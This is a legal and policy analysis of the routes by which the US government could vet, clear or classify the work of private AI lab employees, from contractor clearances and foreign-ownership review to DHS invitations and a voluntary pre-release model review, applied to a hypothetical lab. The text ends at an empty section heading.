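# Legal Routes to Government Security Clearance for Private AI Lab Employees

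## Vetting, clearance and classification

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see its classified information. In the United States, most people who hold one work for the federal government, serve in the armed forces, or work for a company whose contract involves classified information. Most employees of private artificial intelligence (AI) labs fit none of these descriptions, even if their lab sells software to the government, but some handle technology that officials now treat as a national security matter. This section describes the legal means a government could use to vet these employees or classify their work.

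The possible legal routes include contracts, nuclear secrecy law, patent secrecy, safety rules for hazardous sites, export controls, and conditions on mergers and licences. Each covers different people for a different reason. The phrase "security clearance" often refers to four different things, which it helps to separate before comparing the routes.

### Four separate things

Personnel vetting is any official check of a person's identity, record, ties or conduct, before or during access to something sensitive, whether or not it is secret. For example, a crane operator at an American port needs a Transportation Worker Identification Credential to enter the secure parts of the docks without an escort. Before issuing it, the Transportation Security Administration checks her criminal record, her immigration status and any links to terrorism, even though her job involves no classified documents.

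A security clearance is a decision, made after vetting, that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The clearance alone does not entitle the holder to read any particular file. For example, an engineer whose classified project ended last month may still hold a Secret clearance but have no reason to read any Secret document.

A facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company. The contents list in CustomsMobile's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, the federal rulebook for contractors, has separate sections on the eligibility of the company, the eligibility of its employees, and foreign ownership, control or influence. A consultancy can hold a facility clearance without keeping classified documents in its own offices if its consultants do all their classified work in government buildings, and its receptionist needs no clearance.

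Classification is a government decision, or in a few cases a rule of law, that makes it unlawful to disclose certain information to uncleared people. It applies to information, so it can cover a document whose author nobody has vetted. Suppose an inventor with no clearance applies for a patent, and the patent office forbids her to disclose the invention. The Department of Defense's information security manual, *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), requires officials who handle the application to classify it if its contents warrant that. If they do, the inventor knows classified information that she is not formally eligible to access.

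### Levels, need to know and the steps of a clearance

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the current classification rules. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, publishes the text. Officials choose among three levels according to the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe the harm. If there is significant doubt about the level, they use the lower one, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify at all, the information stays unclassified.

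To get access to classified information, a person must have been found eligible by an agency head or a delegate, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know. Need to know is a finding, made inside the executive branch, that someone requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Curiosity and commercial usefulness do not count, so a cleared researcher who wanted a classified report to improve her employer's product would have no need to know it. The order allows exceptions, such as disclosure to ineligible people when there is an imminent threat to life.

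Individuals cannot apply for a US clearance on their own. A government body or cleared contractor must sponsor them and request it. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most background investigations, then checks police, court and credit records and, for the higher levels, interviews the applicant and people who know them.

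In adjudication, an official decides whether to grant a clearance by weighing the applicant's file against thirteen published guidelines, including foreign influence, financial trouble, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. A problem in the file does not automatically rule out a clearance, because the adjudicator is supposed to judge the whole person, including how long ago something happened and whether the applicant disclosed it. Non-citizens normally cannot get a clearance, whatever their record.

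Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people at fixed intervals of several years, but it now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other databases flag new problems as they arise. Some information carries extra conditions beyond its classification level. According to the Department of Defense, a person must consent to random polygraph examinations before entering one of its special access programs, which guard unusually sensitive projects.

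The order requires agencies to establish a need for access to classified information before they start clearance procedures. The government therefore cannot use the clearance system as a general background check on AI lab employees it worries about.

### What the government may classify

One approach is to classify the lab's most valuable technology and then clear the staff who work with it. The classification is the difficult step.

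Section 1.1 of the order, as published by ISOO, sets four conditions that must all be met before information is classified. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must belong to one of eight listed categories. The official must find that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced.

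An advanced AI model could meet the first three conditions fairly easily. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could describe the damage that would result if a foreign military obtained the model. But the model would fail the fourth condition if a company trained it with its own money, for its own customers and without government material, because the government would neither own it nor have commissioned it. The definition of "information" also contains this limit, so a loose reading of section 1.1 would not avoid it.

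A Department of Defense manual limits when officials may classify research that contractors and individuals do at their own expense. If the researchers had no access to related classified information, officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the researchers ask for classification. If a researcher declines to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no interest, "the information may not be classified".

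The rule for cleared contractors supports the same conclusion. Under *§ 117.13 Classification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can become newly classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, and if the government also wholly or partly owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. A lab that had mixed classified government material into its research would be in a weaker position than one that had never accepted any.

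The limit is weakest where it depends on the word "control", which the 2009 order does not define. An administration might argue that heavy regulation of a lab amounts to control of what the lab knows. That argument looks weak because, in an earlier version of the rules, control meant the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originates a private lab's research. The order's sanctions also fit the narrow reading, since they cover government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not companies without such a tie.

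The order has one large exception, a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act takes precedence over the order and makes this information classified from its creation, whoever creates it.

Obama's executive order on classification is old but still in force. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed new appeal procedures under it on 17 August 2026. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), he described the order as the source of the classification rules. ISOO's list of notices shows that the office was still issuing guidance on classified information in late September.

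### Why the question arises at AI labs

An AI lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. People with access to the weights could leak them out of greed or ideology, under blackmail, or through carelessness.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) draws the strongest conclusion from this, proposing federal vetting and clearance of staff for the highest-risk models and a new classification system that would treat models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, argues that the labs are strategic sites under attack by rival intelligence services and that companies cannot defend themselves against a state. He correctly recognizes that clearance would need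 classified material to apply to. His evidence of actual theft is thinner, consisting of an outside report's judgement that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights and designs, general FBI warnings about Chinese espionage, and an indictment over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. His opponents reply that labs already have every commercial reason to guard their work, and that this is enough when combined with export controls.

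The best-documented recent case came a year later. The Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (13 October 2026) gives the official account. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed an engineer, a Saudi national employed by OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Authorities arrested him on 9 October.

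Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. They did not charge him with espionage, though some of their later allegations point to it. They allege that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and he was arrested days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). No jury has heard the case, and when the news broke it was unclear what the device had captured, if anything (Al-Monitor, *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office*, 2026).

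The case is weaker support for clearances than it first appears. According to the government, OpenAI had already denied the engineer access to the room and the meetings. Because he was not a citizen, a clearance requirement would have kept him off any classified project, but not necessarily out of the building. Vetting everyone with a badge would address the problem more directly, but nobody has shown that a check in mid-2025 would have found anything.

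Labs are also building their own security teams. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The increase is clear, although the figures come from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs and depend on how it sorts job titles.

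According to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring colleagues, and told the *Financial Times* that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider threats. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company warned of applicants who use false identities. A private employer can call referees and log who opens which file, but it cannot search intelligence records for an applicant's contacts abroad, which is the main check a government could add.

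The federal government wants tighter security for advanced AI but prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. A June 2026 presidential memo directed agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" alongside an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An administration with those preferences will look first for arrangements that companies accept voluntarily.

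### The test lab

The legal routes are easier to compare when applied to the same company. The hypothetical lab used here develops advanced AI models in the United States. It has some foreign investors and no government contracts. It employs 3,000 people, 600 of whom can access model weights or unreleased models. These round numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real firm.

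The 600 differ in immigration status, which matters because clearance rules and export law treat permanent residents differently. Clearance rules normally exclude all non-citizens, while export law restricts only a "foreign person", a term that does not cover permanent residents.

| Staff who can reach weights or unreleased models | Number | Normally eligible for a US clearance | Foreign person in export law |
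|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 360 | Yes | No |
| Permanent residents | 120 | No | No |
| Visa holders | 120 | No | Yes |

A clearance requirement would exclude 240 people, two fifths of the group, before any background investigation began, while an export restriction could affect at most 120.

Every mechanism faces the same questions:

1. What triggers it?
2. Whom does it vet, and who does the vetting?
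3. What happens to a person or company that refuses?
4. Does it reach the test lab?
5. Would it need new law?

Ordinary classification under Executive Order 13526 requires an official's decision about information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls, and the test lab has none. Its staff therefore have no need for access to classified information, so agencies have no grounds to start clearing them and there is no clearance for anyone to refuse. An agency could change that by acquiring an interest in the research. The lab could also ask for classification itself, but that would shut those 240 colleagues out of whatever became secret. Classifying an unwilling lab's research would take a different rule. A president could rewrite the order without Congress, but whether it could then bind people who never agreed to keep the government's secrets is a constitutional question,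 and a statute would be on firmer legal ground.

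## Clearance through a government contract

Most employees of private companies who hold a US clearance got it through the National Industrial Security Program, the federal system that lets companies work with classified information. The program covers information that the government gives a company or pays it to produce, so an AI lab enters the program only when an agency wants classified work done.

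Two executive orders and a regulation set the rules. President Dwight Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10865 in 1960, the year after the Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* that the Department of Defense had no authority for the procedure it had used to revoke an engineer's clearance. The order lets a contractor's employee learn why the government intends to refuse a clearance and contest the refusal. Executive Order 12829, which President George H. W. Bush signed in January 1993, replaced separate agency systems with a single program and made the Secretary of Defense responsible for running it. The detailed rules for contractors are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which became a regulation in 2021 as part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company agrees to follow these rules when it signs a security agreement with the government.

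### From the contract to the cleared employee

If an Air Force office wants a software firm to analyse Secret radar data, it puts a security clause in the contract and fills in form DD 254, the contract's security specification. The form states the level of clearance the work needs, the kinds of classified information involved, and whether the firm will keep any of it on its own premises.

If the firm has no facility clearance, the Air Force office has to sponsor it for one. A company that already holds a clearance can also sponsor a subcontractor. No firm can apply on its own behalf, and the sponsor must have a real need for the firm to see classified information, so hoping to win classified work later is not enough.

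The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the firm, which must be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. The agency also asks who owns the firm, who lends to it and who could influence it from abroad. At least three people need clearances at the same level as the firm's: the senior manager in charge, the facility security officer, and the official who runs the firm's program against insider threats (harm by people with legitimate access). All three must be US citizens. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the firm formally resolves that they will see nothing classified and cannot interfere with the classified work.

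Ordinary employees enter the process only at this stage. The firm names those who need access, and it must keep the number to a minimum and not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Each person fills in the questionnaire. The firm may use the answers only to check that the form is complete, so a lab could not use them for its own security files. Government investigators and adjudicators handle the rest of the process at the government's expense. The firm cannot overrule a denial of clearance. An employee who declines to fill in the form cannot do the classified work, but the program imposes no other penalty.

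If adjudicators plan to deny a clearance, the applicant receives a written statement of reasons. In Department of Defense cases, she can answer it in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where she may bring a lawyer and question witnesses. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a board, which considers no new evidence. Access must be clearly consistent with the national interest, so doubt counts against the applicant. Under the 1960 order, however, a denial is not a finding about her loyalty.

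### Limited access for non-citizens

A limited access authorization is a narrow exception to the rule that only citizens get clearances. It lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a specified contract. The person must have rare skills that the contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable citizen readily available. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. The authorization never goes above Secret, and it excludes Restricted Data, most intelligence information and anything the government would not release to the person's own country.

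For an AI lab, the condition about the person's country matters most. A British researcher might qualify for a particular project, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not, because the United States would release almost no classified information to China. Permanent residence does not help while she remains a Chinese citizen. Of the 240 non-citizens at the test lab who can access weights or unreleased models, the exception might admit a handful, one contract at a time, so it could not be used to vet them all.

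### Would this route cover an AI lab?

An advocate of clearances could argue that the program already offers what AI labs need, without any new law:

1. The lab has a sponsor.
2. The lab needs classified information.
3. The people who get clearances are the people who handle the weights.
4. Clearing those people protects the weights.

If all four premises hold, clearance through contracts protects the weights. A lab can satisfy some of them without the others.

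Several large AI companies are well placed to find a sponsor. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, which it has designated a supply-chain risk. The test lab has no such agreement and cannot sponsor itself.

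A government contract can lead to clearances only if the work requires access to classified information. An agency can buy a chatbot for drafting letters, and the vendor's engineers can build and maintain it without seeing classified information. If a lab installs its model on a classified network, however, some of its employees will probably have to work on that network and may see what is on it. The test lab does neither kind of work, and none of its research requires classified documents.

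**The people who get clearances.** This premise is doubtful even for the companies in the May agreements. The engineer who gets a model running inside a secure government facility may never touch the system where the company trains its next one, and the researcher who can copy the unreleased model may have no part in the contract. The rule against stockpiling clearances prevents the company from solving this by requesting clearances for everyone.

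Even if an agency found a reason to clear every eligible person in the test lab's sensitive group, it would clear only the 360 citizens. The other 240 people would still have the same access to the weights, and a foreign intelligence service needs only one of them. The lab could choose to remove their access, but the program doesn't require this, and the lab would lose many staff by doing it.

Clearing an employee reduces insider risk somewhat. An investigation may find debts or undisclosed foreign contacts that an employer would miss, and continuous vetting may catch problems that arise later. The guideline on handling protected information also covers an employer's proprietary information, so a cleared engineer who took model weights home could lose her clearance as well as her job.

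But the stronger protections come from classification, and the test lab's weights are unclassified, so the rules on approved computers, locked storage and need to know would not apply to them. The secrecy agreement that a cleared person signs covers classified information, so trade-secret law and the employment contract would still govern copying the weights. Vetting also misses people, such as Edward Snowden, who held a Top Secret clearance as a contractor's employee when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013.

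The argument therefore fails for the test lab, which has neither a sponsor nor a need for classified information. Even with both, most of the problem would remain, as the example of a small contract shows.

### If the lab takes one small classified contract

Suppose an intelligence agency pays the test lab to adapt a model for a classified network. Of the 600 people with access to weights or unreleased models, 20 engineers, all citizens, need to see classified information to do the work. The agency sponsors the lab, which gets a facility clearance, and the lab's three key officials and the 20 engineers get personal clearances. The government has now vetted about 3 per cent of the 600, and the other 580 keep their access without new vetting.

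Copying ordinary weights onto a classified network does not classify the lab's originals. But if the engineers train a copy further on the agency's secret documents, that copy might reveal their contents. The agency would treat it as classified, and only cleared people with a need to know could work on it. The program would then fully protect the government's secrets but not the commercially valuable original weights.

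The contract would also create a new risk for the lab. Under the rule for cleared contractors described earlier, some of its own research could become classified if the agency's secrets got mixed into it. A lab worried about this would keep the 20 engineers and their notes separate from its main research. Some companies go further and put classified work in a cleared subsidiary, formally excluding the parent from access. This protects the secrets and keeps the parent's researchers out of the clearance system.

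A small contract is a poor way to vet a lab, but it could make a second, larger contract easier to take on, because the company would already have a cleared security officer and a working relationship with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

### If the lab's investors are foreign

The program's other distinctive tool is its review of foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is under such influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if that power has never been used.

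The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, including foreign holdings of 5 per cent or more, directors who are not citizens, foreign debts, and foreign income. It also reports whether it earns 30 per cent or more of its revenue from foreign sources in total, which a lab with subscribers around the world could easily do. Declaring a tie does not disqualify the company, but it leads to a negotiation over how to contain the foreign influence. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investors hold.

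| Foreign investors' position | Usual measure | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| A stake, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investors out of classified information and work |
| A right to a board seat, without effective control | Security control agreement | Cleared outside directors join the board and help to oversee security |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business; access to the most sensitive categories may need a further government finding |
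| Effective ownership or control, with the owner stepping back | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights |

The test lab's investors do not trigger a foreign-ownership review today, because the review begins when a sponsor requests a facility clearance and the lab has no sponsor. A government committee can review some foreign investments in companies without contracts, but under a different law. Section 847 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020 also extends foreign-ownership checks to Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not they involve classified work, though it generally exempts commercial products and services.

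If the lab took the small classified contract, it would probably need only a board resolution to address the foreign fund, which would hold 8 per cent of the shares and have no board seat. The lab would need a proxy board only if foreign investors effectively owned or controlled it. The proxy holders would be US citizens with no previous ties to the owner, cleared and approved by the government. They would run the business independently, and the owner would have a say in only a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the company. Under this arrangement, the lab would also need a technology control plan, which sets out who may have access to export-controlled technology, and a system for monitoring communications with the owner.

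Unlike the 20 clearances, a proxy board affects the whole company, including its unclassified research. It is a serious obstacle to a foreign shareholder who asks for the weights, but does much less to stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting a researcher. The government would investigate the proxy holders, but not the 600 people with access to the weights, unless they also worked on the classified contract.

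### Security terms for AI vendors

Congress has begun to use procurement law to address the security of vendors' unclassified models, which the clearance program does not cover. It is doing this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

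The relevant provision, Section 1513, requires the Department of Defense to take two steps, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). First, the department must work with industry and academia on a framework of physical and cyber security practices for AI systems that addresses insider threats, poisoned training data and deliberate tampering. It must then amend its procurement rules, or do something similar, so that the practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

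The insider-threat element is the closest the act comes to personnel vetting at AI companies, but it falls short of a clearance requirement. *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), which the AI safety organization Apollo Research wrote just before the Senate took up the final bill, lists continuous monitoring and incident reporting among the practices the framework must include. A contractor could do both with its own staff. The framework is also meant to build on existing cybersecurity schemes such as the department's certification program for contractors, which concerns sensitive but unclassified information. Nothing in the framework makes an engineer eligible to see classified information or lets the government investigate her.

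It is still unclear how demanding the practices will be. The act directs the department to weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that security will get equal weight, because a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth puts speed first. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to review its purchasing so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. These instructions allow strict security terms but give officials little reason to write them.

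The department had to send Congress's defence committees a progress report on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still treated the framework as future work and advised experts to look for chances to comment on it. No contract clause implementing the section had appeared by then. The section therefore imposes a duty on the department but so far requires little of its vendors.

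Section 6601, a neighbouring provision that reaches beyond contractors, directs the National Security Agency to produce guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The test lab could choose to follow that guidance, but guidance of this kind does not require it to vet anyone.

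### The bills for fiscal 2027

In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed firmer duties for suppliers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would add a reporting clause to their Pentagon contracts. Contractors would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights or a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access through insiders, "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations", and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour. Existing contracts would need the clause within 90 days of enactment. The bill does not require contractors to vet staff, so they would have no new duty to look for spies.

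The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee on 2 June. Thirteen days later the committee reported its own defence bill, S. 4784, which covers some of Gillibrand's subject matter. The committee's summary lists statutory rules for autonomous weapons and a central repository for incident reports, but its AI items do not include a duty on vendors to report stolen weights. The only AI item that bears directly on contractors' costs is a grant scheme to help small firms get cybersecurity certification. The bill would also loosen the clearance rulebook, the NISPOM, by ordering a plan to remove unnecessary procedures for work under AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and Britain. The summary lists no other change to the rulebook.

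The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas, would have the Secretary of Defense issue guidance for AI contractors on reducing espionage and insider threats. The guidance would identify sensitive roles and cover personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring. The amendment expressly makes compliance voluntary, but companies could still use the guidance to learn which jobs the government considers sensitive and what kind of check it considers adequate.

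The reporting duty returned in October, when Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill, which Vincent describes in detail, keeps the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and adds voluntary guidance. It applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

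The access requirement could matter more than the deadlines. If the regulations required names, counterintelligence officials could in principle check them against intelligence records, which a private employer cannot do. The government would then be vetting employees without a clearance, an application or a right of appeal. However, Vincent's account includes no such checks, and depending on how the Pentagon wrote the rule, a list of job titles and headcounts might satisfy it.

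Banks has presented the reporting duty as part of the annual defence bill (Fox, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*), but it is uncertain whether the duty will stay in the bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams (2026), *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Industry groups were lobbying for additions in early November (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

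None of these proposals would cover the test lab, even if enacted, because each depends on a contract with the Pentagon. The small classified contract would bring the lab under S. 4656 if the Pentagon were the customer and had designated the model as a frontier model, but it would fall far short of the $100 million threshold in the October bill. A lab could avoid these duties by declining the work, and the government would then need another reason to clear its employees.

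## Clearance by invitation, without a contract

The government sometimes clears people so that it can share classified information with them. Suppose foreign hackers are inside a gas company's control systems. The company's head of security is the person who can act on a warning, but if the warning is Secret, she needs a clearance to read it. She has no government contract, so she cannot get a clearance through the contractor program.

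The Obama White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) covers private-sector employees who are invited to get a clearance without a contract. It sets the rules for how federal agencies share classified information with state, local and tribal officials and the private sector, and puts the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge. Nuclear access permits, an older route that also requires no contract, come under a separate statute.

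### How an invitation works

In 2006, DHS began granting security clearances to people in the private sector who protect critical infrastructure, such as power plants and banks. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* of the program, a federal official has to nominate each candidate, who must be a leader in her industry's dealings with government, an owner or senior executive able to change how the infrastructure is run, or a subject-matter expert.

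The nominator writes a justification and a senior official approves it. A security specialist asks for the nominee's date of birth and social security number only after that approval, as DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) describes. The nominee then follows much the same path as a contractor's employee, with the long questionnaire, fingerprints and a credit check. The clearance is usually Secret, but the sponsoring agency can allow a higher level if it finds, case by case, that the person has a demonstrated and foreseeable need for it.

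The nominee pays no fee and receives no pay for her time. Under the 2010 order, DHS processes the application and the sponsoring agency normally reimburses DHS. DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2023) estimates about 550 nominations a year nationwide. The previous estimate was 660, according to *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that runs the program. One and a half staff handled the paperwork at a cost of about $300,000 a year, or roughly $550 per nominee, not including background investigations.

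Two changes in 2015 widened the program. In Executive Order 13691, Obama made DHS responsible for sharing classified information about cyber threats with infrastructure companies. Under the resulting scheme in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company names a security contact who keeps track of its cleared employees and reports to DHS. Congress then wrote the clearance program into statute. The U.S. Code now opens it to infrastructure owners and operators, industry bodies and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". Under that last phrase, the Secretary of Homeland Security could admit AI lab staff without first deciding that a lab is critical infrastructure.

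The cleared person may use what the agency shows her to protect her company, but she may not pass it to uncleared colleagues. The head of security at the gas company could order her engineers to replace a piece of equipment, but she might be unable to tell them why. The information stays under federal control, and if the company wants to keep it on site, the Pentagon or another responsible agency must inspect the premises under the contractor rules. When the 2010 order came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called a clearance a mixed blessing that some qualified people might choose to forgo.

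### The offer to AI companies

President Trump made a broader offer to AI companies on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to take part through its AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

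The memorandum does not define that last item. It might mean advice on screening applicants, or it might mean that an agency checks a lab's staff list against intelligence records, which could ease the limits that state privacy law puts on an employer's own enquiries. Neither reading involves a clearance, so neither excludes non-citizens. At the test lab, a name check could cover all 600 people who can access weights or unreleased models, not only the 360 who are citizens.

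It would also give those 600 people less protection. A contractor's employee can get written reasons and a hearing, but the memorandum provides no equivalent and states that it creates no enforceable rights. It also doesn't specify whether the agency would give the lab a reason, only a yes or no, or nothing at all. An engineer might lose her access to the weights because she shares a name with a suspect, and never learn that anyone had checked her.

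The 120 days ended on 3 October. Since then, no agency appears to have said publicly that it has helped a lab vet anyone. This silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because neither the agencies nor the labs have much reason to publicize such an arrangement.

On 4 October Trump publicly announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms. It adopted its charter on 15 October, two days after prosecutors announced the charges against the former OpenAI engineer. The adoption started another 120-day clock, which runs to mid-February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it did commission a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Staff vetting could fit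 under the last heading.

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA has no visible place in the task force. The task force now coordinates with the labs, but it is missing the agency that has a working system for clearing private individuals without contracts. The intelligence agencies can sponsor clearances themselves, but they would do so outside the channel that DHS has run since 2006.

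Accepting help from the AI Security Center is also voluntary for labs. Section 704 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would give the centre additional functions and requirements. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May. Congress often passes its intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished in early November.

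### The pre-release review

A second voluntary scheme deals with models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, three days before the memorandum. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, set out how it works:

1. Agencies write classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other offices, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
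3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before wider release.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

The order does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

A lab's staff do not need clearances to take part in the third step, because setting up an account for government testers or handing over a copy of the model does not expose them to classified information. They may need clearances afterwards to learn how the model did. The tests are classified, so anyone who reads the questions, or results that would reveal them, needs a clearance and a need to know. Levi and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider which employees should obtain or keep clearances. Tests written by the NSA may well be classified above Secret, and the sponsor would then have to justify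 the higher level for each person.

A lab can also take part and learn very little. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office says the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers. The letter concerns reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, a lab would now need cleared staff to see an evaluation it could once have read on a public website.

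The details of the review are hard to check because the White House decided to show the framework only to selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported in August in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework could contain terms on staff vetting that outsiders have not seen. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models and was talking to leading developers, but he did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Models whose weights anyone can download are outside the scheme.

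### A few dozen people at the test lab

Suppose the NSA labels the test lab's next model a covered frontier model and the lab agrees to the review. Officials want to discuss the results and warn the lab about attempts to steal its weights, so they nominate 36 employees, all citizens: 24 researchers who test the lab's models and 12 security staff who have no access to the weights. DHS can process their clearances under the existing order and statute, at the government's expense, without action by Congress or a contract with the lab.

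The government has investigated 24 of the lab's 600 employees, or 4 per cent, so most of the lab remains unvetted. It could not easily investigate many more by this route. Nominating all 360 eligible citizens would take up about two thirds of the program's usual annual intake. Each nomination would also need its own written reason why that person must see classified information, and most of the 360 have no such reason.

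The lab can also decline to take part. It would miss the briefings, but the order sets no penalty. If one of the 24 researchers fails the investigation, the lab might not learn why. The government will not show her the test results, but she can still open the weights at work.

The vetting offer in the memorandum would come closer to vetting the whole lab, since an agency could check all 600 people. The results would not be binding, so the lab could keep an employee the agency had flagged, although few security chiefs would leave her with access to the weights after a warning from a counterintelligence officer. In practice, the lab would probably act on the government's judgement without being able to examine it.

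As with a small classified contract, accepting could put some of the lab's own research at risk of being classified. If one of the 24 used a hacking technique from the classified tests to train the next model, officials would have a much better argument for classifying part of that model. A careful lab would therefore brief people who do not train models, but that would move the vetting even further from the staff who matter most.

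### Pressure to take part

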